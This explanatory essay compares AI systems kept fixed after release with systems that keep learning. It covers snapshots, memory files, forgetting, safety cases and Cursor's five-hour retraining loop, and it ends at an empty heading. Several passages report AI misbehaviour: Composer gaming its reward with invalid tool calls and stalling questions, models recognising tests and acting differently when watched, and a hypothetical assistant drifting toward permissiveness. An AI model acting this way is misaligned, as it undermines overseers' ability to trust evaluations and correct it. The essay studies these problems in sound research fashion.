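# Fixed or Self-Updating AI Systems: Safety, Control of Change, and Trust

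## The ways a deployed AI system can change

Once an AI system is deployed, meaning that it has passed from its builders to its users, the developer can keep it as it was when tested or let it continue to change. A fixed system should behave next year much as it did in testing, including any faults. Changes can correct those faults and keep the system up to date, but they can also introduce faults that no tester has seen. Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about how much change to allow and who should control it.

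Few products are wholly fixed or wholly fluid. Usually one part stands still while another moves, so it helps to know the parts.

### One coding assistant over a year

Suppose a programmer starts using Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, in the autumn of 2025. The programmer types a request, and the assistant reads files, edits code and runs tests. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning, in the strict sense, is a change in these weights. In today's leading models this learning stops at release, so the weights stay the same even if the programmer praises a good piece of work.

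A *snapshot* is a saved version of a model whose weights no longer change. The programmer picks Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose model ID is claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929; the last eight digits are the date of the snapshot. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and an improved version gets a new one.

The *harness* consists of the standing instructions, tools, settings and memory handling that turn a model from a text generator into a working assistant. It has its own version numbers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding tools also use, from version 2.1.277 onward in projects that have no Claude-specific instruction file. A programmer who installs that update may find the assistant following rules it ignored the day before, even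 though the model's weights haven't changed.

A system can also change through *external memory*, stored text that it writes and reads in later sessions while its weights stay the same. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, the text the model can take in at once. Two kinds of file carry information between sessions. People write CLAUDE.md files to set out build commands and house rules, and the assistant writes "auto memory" files to record corrections and preferences. If the programmer asks it to remember to install packages with pnpm and never with npm, it saves a note in a plain text file on the programmer's machine. An index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every later conversation. The feature is on by default in local sessions, and the programmer can open, edit or delete any note. As notes accumulate, the same request may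 well produce different code than it did months earlier. Claude Code supplies the notes as context but does not enforce them, so the model may not always follow them.

The year ends with a forced change of model. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. The pinned snapshot therefore lasted fourteen months, and then the weights changed all at once. The notes stay on disk, so the new model now reads what the old one wrote. This can cause problems, and Claude Code includes a command that checks a project's instruction files for instructions written for older models, among other problems.

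### Three sources of change

The programmer's assistant changed for different reasons. The move to Sonnet 5.5 and the new handling of AGENTS.md were *release updates*, changes that the developer deliberately ships as a new version of the model or its harness. The note about pnpm, which nobody at Anthropic decided on or tested, was an example of *continual learning*, lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its own experience in use.

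*Self-modification* is a change to a system's weights, code or instructions that the system itself chooses or carries out. An opinion piece in Mint describes a method, published by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2025, in which a language model writes its own training notes and uses them to update its weights. A model with one billion parameters (roughly, weights), which is small by current standards, solved none of the puzzles in a test set before using this method and over 70% with it. In a simpler case already in daily use, a command has Claude Code study a project and draft a CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions that it will read in every later session.

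These categories overlap. An auto memory note comes from experience, but the system also writes it, so it could count as continual learning or as mild self-modification. For control, it may matter more whether a person must approve a change before it takes effect. Claude Code is inconsistent about this, perhaps sensibly. When a CLAUDE.md file already exists, the drafting command suggests improvements without changing it, and the audit command changes nothing until the user tells it to apply the edits. With auto memory, the assistant saves the note first, and the user can review it later but doesn't have to.

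### Levels of continual learning

Who started a change does not determine where it is kept. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts systems by where their changes are kept.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | Every request would arrive with no history |
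| Learning within a session (CL1) | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A correction at ten o'clock shapes the code written at eleven |
| Learning through storage (CL2) | An external store | Across sessions | The note about pnpm |
| Learning in the weights (CL3) | The weights, or other parameters such as how the system's models connect | Across sessions | Absent |

One system can combine several levels. Learning within a session leaves no trace once the session closes, so a definition that requires lasting change would exclude it. Pacchiardi and colleagues are interested in adaptation that happens continuously and without anyone ordering it, so they exclude new releases from the developer and one-off fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) that a user starts. They also point out that storage and weights can change separately for each user or centrally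 for everyone. When they change centrally, one person's sessions can alter what other users get.

Their notation defines "frozen" precisely. The user's input is *x*, and the system's internal state is *z*, which includes everything the system brings to the exchange, such as earlier messages, stored memories, settings and the weights themselves. The system draws its output from a probability distribution, *p*( · | *z*, *x*), so the odds of each possible answer depend on both the state and the input. After each exchange, an update rule produces a new *z* from the input, the output and any feedback from the surroundings, such as a failed test. A system is frozen when *z* never changes, so that the odds depend only on *x*, for every user on every day. A frozen system can still word its answer to the same input differently on two tries, because it picks each answer at random from the same distribution.

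Once *z* can change, two copies of the same release can diverge. If one is used at a bank and the other at a games studio, after six months they may assign different probabilities to the possible answers to the same question. Pacchiardi and colleagues call each copy's path a trajectory, and argue that testers should study trajectories as well as the snapshot at release. Trajectories are hard to predict partly because the system selects some of the inputs that later shape it, as when an assistant decides which file to open next.

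Hardly any chat product is frozen by this strict definition, because the second reply in a conversation already depends on the first. People who call a model "frozen" generally mean only that its weights are constant, but a product with constant weights can still behave differently from one week to the next.

### Catastrophic forgetting

An assistant could improve on the job by updating its weights as it is used, but a long-standing technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new. The same weights serve many abilities, and training on new examples changes them in whatever direction reduces errors on those examples. Unless the training also includes old examples, nothing in the procedure protects what the model could do before. A model that trained for months on one company's code could get steadily better at that code and worse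 at, say, French.

Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers now routinely fine-tune large models and get usable models back, so Transformer's description of the loss as sudden, complete and no less inevitable in modern models is too strong for current practice. Usually one domain gains at the expense of others, which is closer to "unbalanced specialisation", the term that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer.

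A system with fixed weights keeps its abilities but learns little, while one that updates its weights can learn more but risks forgetting. The available remedies are compromises. Developers can mix old training data with the new, which requires extra computation. They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. This takes little computation and works for modest adjustments, but Transformer reports that it cannot handle larger changes of skill. External memory avoids forgetting because writing a note overwrites no weights, but it only gives the model information to look up, which is not the same as learning a skill such as parallel parking.

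Google researchers have tried to design models that combine stable and self-updating parts. Their Titans architecture, from December 2024, keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network some layers that adjust immediately and others that change slowly. A test model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Liu added that when several learning systems run in parallel, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

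### Where commercial systems stand in late 2026

Release updates are now frequent. Anthropic's *Release notes* record model launches on eight dates between 5 February and 1 September 2026, about one a month. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June; Anthropic suspended access to it three days later and began restoring it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already lists the model as "legacy", with retirement possible from June 2027, and *Claude Fable 5.2* describes its second successor in under six months. OpenAI's pace is similar. Its *Changelog* shows additions to its main GPT line on five dates between 9 July and 26 October, with GPT-6.1 Sol released one week after GPT-6 Sol.

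Whether a user notices a new version depends on how it arrives. Software developers who build on these models can specify a snapshot and keep using it until the provider retires it, or they can choose a name that points to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company introduced it on 28 May and had updated it three times by 7 October, but recommends its named models for products in regular use. People who use the apps often get a new default without asking for it. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Apple's next operating systems also switched Siri's ChatGPT requests to GPT-5, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI's *Release notes* for 26 October 2026 say that, for some subscribers, a preset may run GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Google was more cautious with its security tool CodeMender. Google Cloud's *Gemini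 Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* of 23 November add Gemini 4 Neon as an option and keep the older Gemini 3.8 Flash as the default.

Even a pinned snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model ID fixed but reserves the right to change the systems around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that samples each word. It acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Some changes are larger. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

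Learning through storage is now an ordinary consumer feature. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving memories, mostly when users explicitly asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past conversations unprompted. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system built on that process, which began rolling out in June 2026. The new system revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. In the notation above, *z* can change while the user is away. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored.

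Claude's memory became available to free users in March 2026. Since July, it has consisted of separate entries that the model reads and updates during a conversation, instead of one summary a day. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual plans but not for Team and Enterprise customers. It also offers memory to companies that build their own agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. In May, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported on an added process in which agents review recent work, identify recurring mistakes and store what may help next time. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* labels that process a research preview.

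Memory and release updates can also affect the same product. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their earlier conversations and stated preferences can carry over to newer models. The company presents this as continuity, which it is for the user, but it also means that a new snapshot may start work with years of accumulated state that testers did not have in the laboratory.

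Commercial products still rarely learn by updating their weights, although the coding company Cursor has retrained a model on its users' sessions and shipped the result as often as every five hours. Early in 2026, Transformer quoted Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" within the year. As of December, Anthropic's own models still ship with fixed weights. According to the Mint piece, safety worries are probably all that holds the laboratories back. By Liu's account, the science is also unfinished, because researchers still have to feed such models neatly packaged data and work out which parts to update, and when.

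## The case for keeping a tested system fixed

Laboratories hesitate to let models learn on the job partly because of a problem with evidence. A developer's claim that a system is safe enough to release rests mostly on tests, and the results apply to the particular system tested. If that system stays the same after release, the results also apply to the system people use.

### A safety case covers one system

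Developers can set out such a claim in a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. A safety case covers one model, unlike a company's general safety policy, which covers all its advanced models. The paper sketches a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The sketch allows for some change, including a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. If changes exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

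*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, where retraining, new data and added tools invalidate the earlier evidence. Certification experts began their work on machine learning with systems that had stopped learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers only techniques whose learning ends before the system enters service, a limit its working group called pragmatic. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also keeps to systems that do not change their behaviour in operation. The experts' choice to start with fixed systems doesn't prove that learning systems can't be certified.

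### CodeBot

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. If its weights stay fixed, a programmer who opens it six months later gets the same model that passed.

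Suppose CodeBot now updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It learns more about exploiting vulnerabilities from some users who are security researchers and discuss them for good reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. Complying tends to satisfy people, so over thousands of exchanges the updates make refusals rarer. CodeBot becomes more permissive even though nobody has attacked it and no developer has decided to make that change. The malware report now describes an earlier version of the model that users can no longer access.

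A failure rate estimated from tests applies only to the version tested. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials, using the kind of requests that users will send, and see no failures. They can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, because a system that failed that often would pass every trial only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the system changes after the last trial, that limit may no longer hold.

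Developers already carry evidence over in this way. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, in Claude Mythos 5, and expected a similar level in Claude Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model.

### Investigating accidents and naming versions

If a fixed CodeBot deletes a customer's database, an engineer can load the same snapshot, restore the same files and instructions, and run the request again as often as necessary. If CodeBot has kept learning, the engineer must first recover the weights it had that day. Even then, the fault may come from the original training, something learned in use, or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects this difficulty to strain liability rules, which depend on someone being able to identify a decision.

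Version names need the same stability. "GPT-4-0613" identifies one model, whereas a system that learns continuously has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. Even without continual learning, a name that can refer to different versions causes trouble. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. By the time of the second test, a customer still relying on the first result would have been badly misinformed.

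A fixed system also lets ordinary users learn its faults through everyday use. A programmer who discovers that an assistant often gets time zones wrong can check every line of date code it writes. This habit helps only as long as the assistant keeps making the same kind of mistake.

### The last-mover advantage

Developers first train a language model on text, then shape how it treats people and harmful requests in a stage called post-training. In a fixed system, training ends there. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on learning agents, calls the benefit a *last-mover advantage* because safety training comes last and no later training overwrites it. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raised the underlying worry that technical alignment research assumes frozen weights.

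The order matters because a model's refusals and skills share the same weights. In the laboratory, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove any that reward bad conduct. A model that continues training at work learns from whatever counts as success there. The essay compares this to human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and salespeople may become better at manipulation. Many jobs would teach a model only good habits, but the developer would no longer be choosing what it learns.

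Data filtering would also lose much of its value. Developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model first trains on. A fixed model may still find that material later, but it can absorb only a limited amount in one conversation. A learning model could retain it permanently, and a malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless to a filter.

Only developers who keep control of the weights have this advantage. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can train it further, and then the developer's safety training no longer comes last. If the safety training was poor, freezing the model also preserves its flaws.

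### Chan's argument about static models

Stephanie Chan, who researches continual learning, argues in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that two standard practices assume a model that doesn't change. One is the safety analysis behind a model card, the document that reports a model's test results. The other is alignment training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Both happen before deployment and cost too much to repeat continually. Chan gave the talk at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and updated it for Harvard and Stanford in February 2026.

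In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Testing every version would take 720,000 rounds of evaluation a day. More frequent testing also creates a hazard, because a model that learns from its surroundings may adapt to the tests.

Chan's claim about cost may be too sweeping. Cursor retrains a model every few hours, which suggests that small rounds of reinforcement learning are affordable, though repeating a frontier model's whole post-training is a much larger job. Chan also lists methods that might still work after the change, but she doubts they would be enough. Classifiers can check outputs during use. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between answers, so it can be used when the right answer may change. If *f* alters an input *x* in a way that should make no difference, the model should respond to *f*(*x*) as it does to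 *x*. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law in the same way by day and by night, even after the law has changed.

In her talk, she calls for targeted, gradual learning methods, not a permanent freeze on models. The Oxford piece also describes evaluating once and deploying forever as a temporary practice. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that today's safety methods need a fixed model and nobody has replacements ready.

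### Identical weights, different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one such model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. They set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), to zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable token, so the answers should all have matched. Instead, they got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

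The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can alter a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines split their long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. In the notation introduced earlier, the odds of an answer should depend only on the state *z* and the input *x*. In practice they also depend slightly on the batch size *b*, which the user cannot control, giving *p*( · | *z*, *x*, *b*).

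Defenders of fixed systems can reply that engineers know how to remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later that month, LMSYS added the approach to SGLang, a program for running models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem" and describes another system that enforces it only for the traffic that needs it.

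The evidence is less settled on how much the variation matters for safety. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. It concludes that the variation probably does not explain why models differ on benchmarks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, cites experiments in which a model's accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between runs.

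An unchanged model can also be inconsistent in what it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four unchanged models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across the runs. Those figures include changes of temperature, which a fixed product would not make. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts still got different verdicts, partly because the AI judge grading the answers was inconsistent. Verdicts varied mostly on borderline material. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm.

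These results are evidence against testing each prompt only once, not against keeping a model fixed. Any one throw of a die is unpredictable, but its odds stay the same, so we can estimate them from enough throws. Kaplan compared two independent samples from the same unchanged model and found no difference beyond noise. In a learning system the odds also change, so older samples become a less reliable guide to its current behavior.

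### Prompts, settings and memory

Phrasing alone can change how a fixed model behaves. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) cite UK AI Security Institute work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. Settings can also change a model's behavior. Kaplan deliberately trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice and found that its answers looked sound when it reasoned first, but much worse when the same weights answered without reasoning.

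Memory is harder to deal with because, contrary to what the Oxford piece says, interactions with a fixed model no longer always start fresh. Some products load saved notes by default. The Oxford piece treats such stored memories as separate from continual learning. Testers can run thousands of scenarios on a new model, but they can't easily reproduce months of notes in which one event led to another.

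Developers don't always define clearly what they tested. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

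It makes sense to fix more than the weights. A hospital could also fix the standing instructions, tools and reasoning setting, switch memory off, and test the whole package. A personal assistant that people buy for its memory can't be fixed this way, so there is less reason to assume that its test results still apply in use.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that stays fixed can still behave better in tests than in use. During a test for political sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three staged scenarios, involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The company did not trust the results because the model had so often shown that it recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator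 that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

Many AI models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into the two categories. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

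A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, a model suspected a test and still took the unsafe action. Kaplan found no sign that recognition had affected his results. But *SayDo* also found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it did not. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and saw covert misbehaviour rise.

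Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap, ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>, as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is under the limit of 10%. But if ED is −20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of ordinary use. Averaging more runs of the same test won't expose the problem, because every run has the same bias.

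The most damaging objection to relying on a fixed system's tests is that the system may recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was significant and did not always show in its words. Inferring Fable 5's alignment from Mythos 5's good result is therefore subject to the same uncertainty.

Defenders can answer that learning makes the problem worse. CodeBot might learn to be careful only when questions look formal and systematic. With a fixed model, testers can at least compare behavior on matched tasks in test-like and ordinary settings, and the gap they measure still applies to the model in use. They can also improve a poor test and run it again on the same model. Some findings hold even if a model behaves differently in tests. For example, a model that produces working malware in a test is able to produce it.

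Even a good test covers only the conditions the testers thought to include. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue for systems that keep learning, but accept that a checkers program that has solved the game does not need to. CodeBot's work changes more, since programmers will soon ask it about software libraries created after its training ended.

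## The case for a system that keeps learning

A fixed CodeBot will handle questions about newer software libraries badly until somebody replaces it. People who want AI systems to keep learning see this as a small example of a general problem. They argue that the world changes, that a fixed model repeats mistakes its users have already corrected, and that people learn most skilled work by doing it. They therefore consider a system that cannot learn from use unfinished, however well it did in its tests.

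### Inputs that change after training

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Developers train a model on a fixed collection of data, mostly from the internet, but the data it has to handle after release may differ considerably. A bigger collection doesn't solve this, because real life always produces rare cases that no collection contains, and the mix of cases keeps changing. When the mismatch gets bad enough, human experts gather new data and build a new model, so the learning still happens, but engineers do it by hand.

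Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by watching, as infants do when they tune in to the sounds of their own language. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they work out how to walk. System M controls which of the two learns, when, and from what, a job research engineers do now. The researchers think fully autonomous learners of this kind are probably decades away. They also acknowledge that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest auditing System M and keeping the power to constrain it.

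*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. A prediction model in this setting has to learn each new configuration and stay accurate on the older ones, which are still in production. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often impractical because the machines generate too much of it. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

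Those alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning, other online learning methods and a separate model for each configuration, so many of them were adapting too. The 40% is evidence that learning well helps when products change, but it doesn't measure how quickly a model gets worse without updates.

### Learning on the job

The best-known version of the argument about work comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described working for perhaps a hundred hours to get language models to help produce the show. He rated their transcript rewrites and clip selections at about five out of ten, and they didn't improve. Human editors improved by noticing small things about the audience and adjusting.

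Patel compares working with a fixed model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next student a page of notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. Models do adapt within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of a shared essay, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but what it had learned was lost when the session ended. Summarising the session only partly helps. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it.

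Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, goes further. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a human being is not a general intelligence in the sense of having every skill from the start, because people have a foundation and learn the rest. Sutskever imagines releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", keen and quick but ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error during deployment. If such a system were released, tests beforehand could cover only how it behaves before it learns the job, and most of what matters to a patient or an employer would come later.

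Patel adds that copies of one model, unlike people, could work in thousands of occupations and pool what they learned. Such a model might become superintelligent in practice without a better algorithm, which is a reason both to value it and to be nervous about it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shares Patel's general outlook but disagrees with his diagnosis. In a reply to the essay, he argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples for each lesson, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree. He thinks that for most useful tasks, something other than difficulty learning on the job is holding the models back.

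The forecasts differ by years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A commenter who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds by the end of 2028, and expected developers to start clumsily, fine-tuning the model every week and then every day, partly on data from real jobs. Patel predicted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that laboratories would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

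A year later, the first half of that looks about right if we use the label loosely. ChatGPT and Claude now revise their stored memories, and Cursor's frequent retraining resembles the clumsy stage described in the *AI 2027* comment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

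### Safety through correction

A fixed model keeps its known faults for as long as it stays in service. Suppose an assistant turns out to write passwords into log files. Every customer who has pinned that version keeps the fault until they switch to another, perhaps more than a year later. A system that learns from corrections might stop logging passwords within hours.

Patel put a broader version of this argument to Sutskever. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel thinks this is mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and less because people thought hard about safety in advance. Sutskever now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually and early, largely because people find it so hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet.

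The history of airliners and Linux supports correcting systems quickly after release, but it does not show that a deployed system should make the corrections itself. When an airliner has a rough landing, investigators find the cause, engineers change the design, and someone tests the change before the fleet gets it. Linux also improves through patches that people write and review.

A better argument for learning from use specifically is that it provides feedback for alignment training. Real users show developers directly how people react to a model's behaviour, which before release developers have to guess or build a second model to imitate. A developer who trains on recent use could see within days that an assistant has become too eager to agree, or asks permission too often, and correct it without waiting for the next big training run.

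Some advocates would also keep the lessons in a form that people can read. A supervisor can open a file of notes, find the sentence "skip the security check when the build is slow", and delete it. In the weights, the same lesson would be spread across many numbers. Greenblatt thinks the best route to continual learning may build on how models already use text in context, but warns that carrying the memory in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read, would greatly increase the risk of misalignment. Readable notes also carry risks, such as false or planted entries.

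### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor, and it has gone further than most companies in training on its own users' work. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

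0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above one in four. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to wave away.

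The mathematics also explains why Cursor ships so often. Write θ for the weights, π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* for the reward. The direction in which to move the weights is

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*)].

Training makes each of the model's actions more or less likely according to the reward it earned. The average over these actions is correct only if they came from the current weights. After one update, the existing data come from the previous model, so the company has to release the new one to users to collect more. For Tab, each round took one and a half to two hours.

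In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for larger jobs such as editing several files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Users work with the current snapshot, which Cursor calls a checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond. One cycle gathers billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
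3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights in the direction the rewards indicate.
4. The new version goes through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor ships the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they would soon add up to a substantial improvement if a company could keep making them. All three measures concern usefulness and speed, so they would not show whether the code had become less secure.

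The loop also taught Composer to cheat. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failing a hard task by making an invalid call. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

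The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, and its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate steadied.

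Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulated exercise simply gets a higher score, whereas a programmer trying to finish a job is less forgiving, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". That holds for faults that annoy people. It would not have stopped CodeBot from becoming more permissive, because that was exactly what its users wanted. Nor would it catch working code with a hidden security hole, because the satisfied user keeps the edit and the reward goes up.

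### What experience adds, measured

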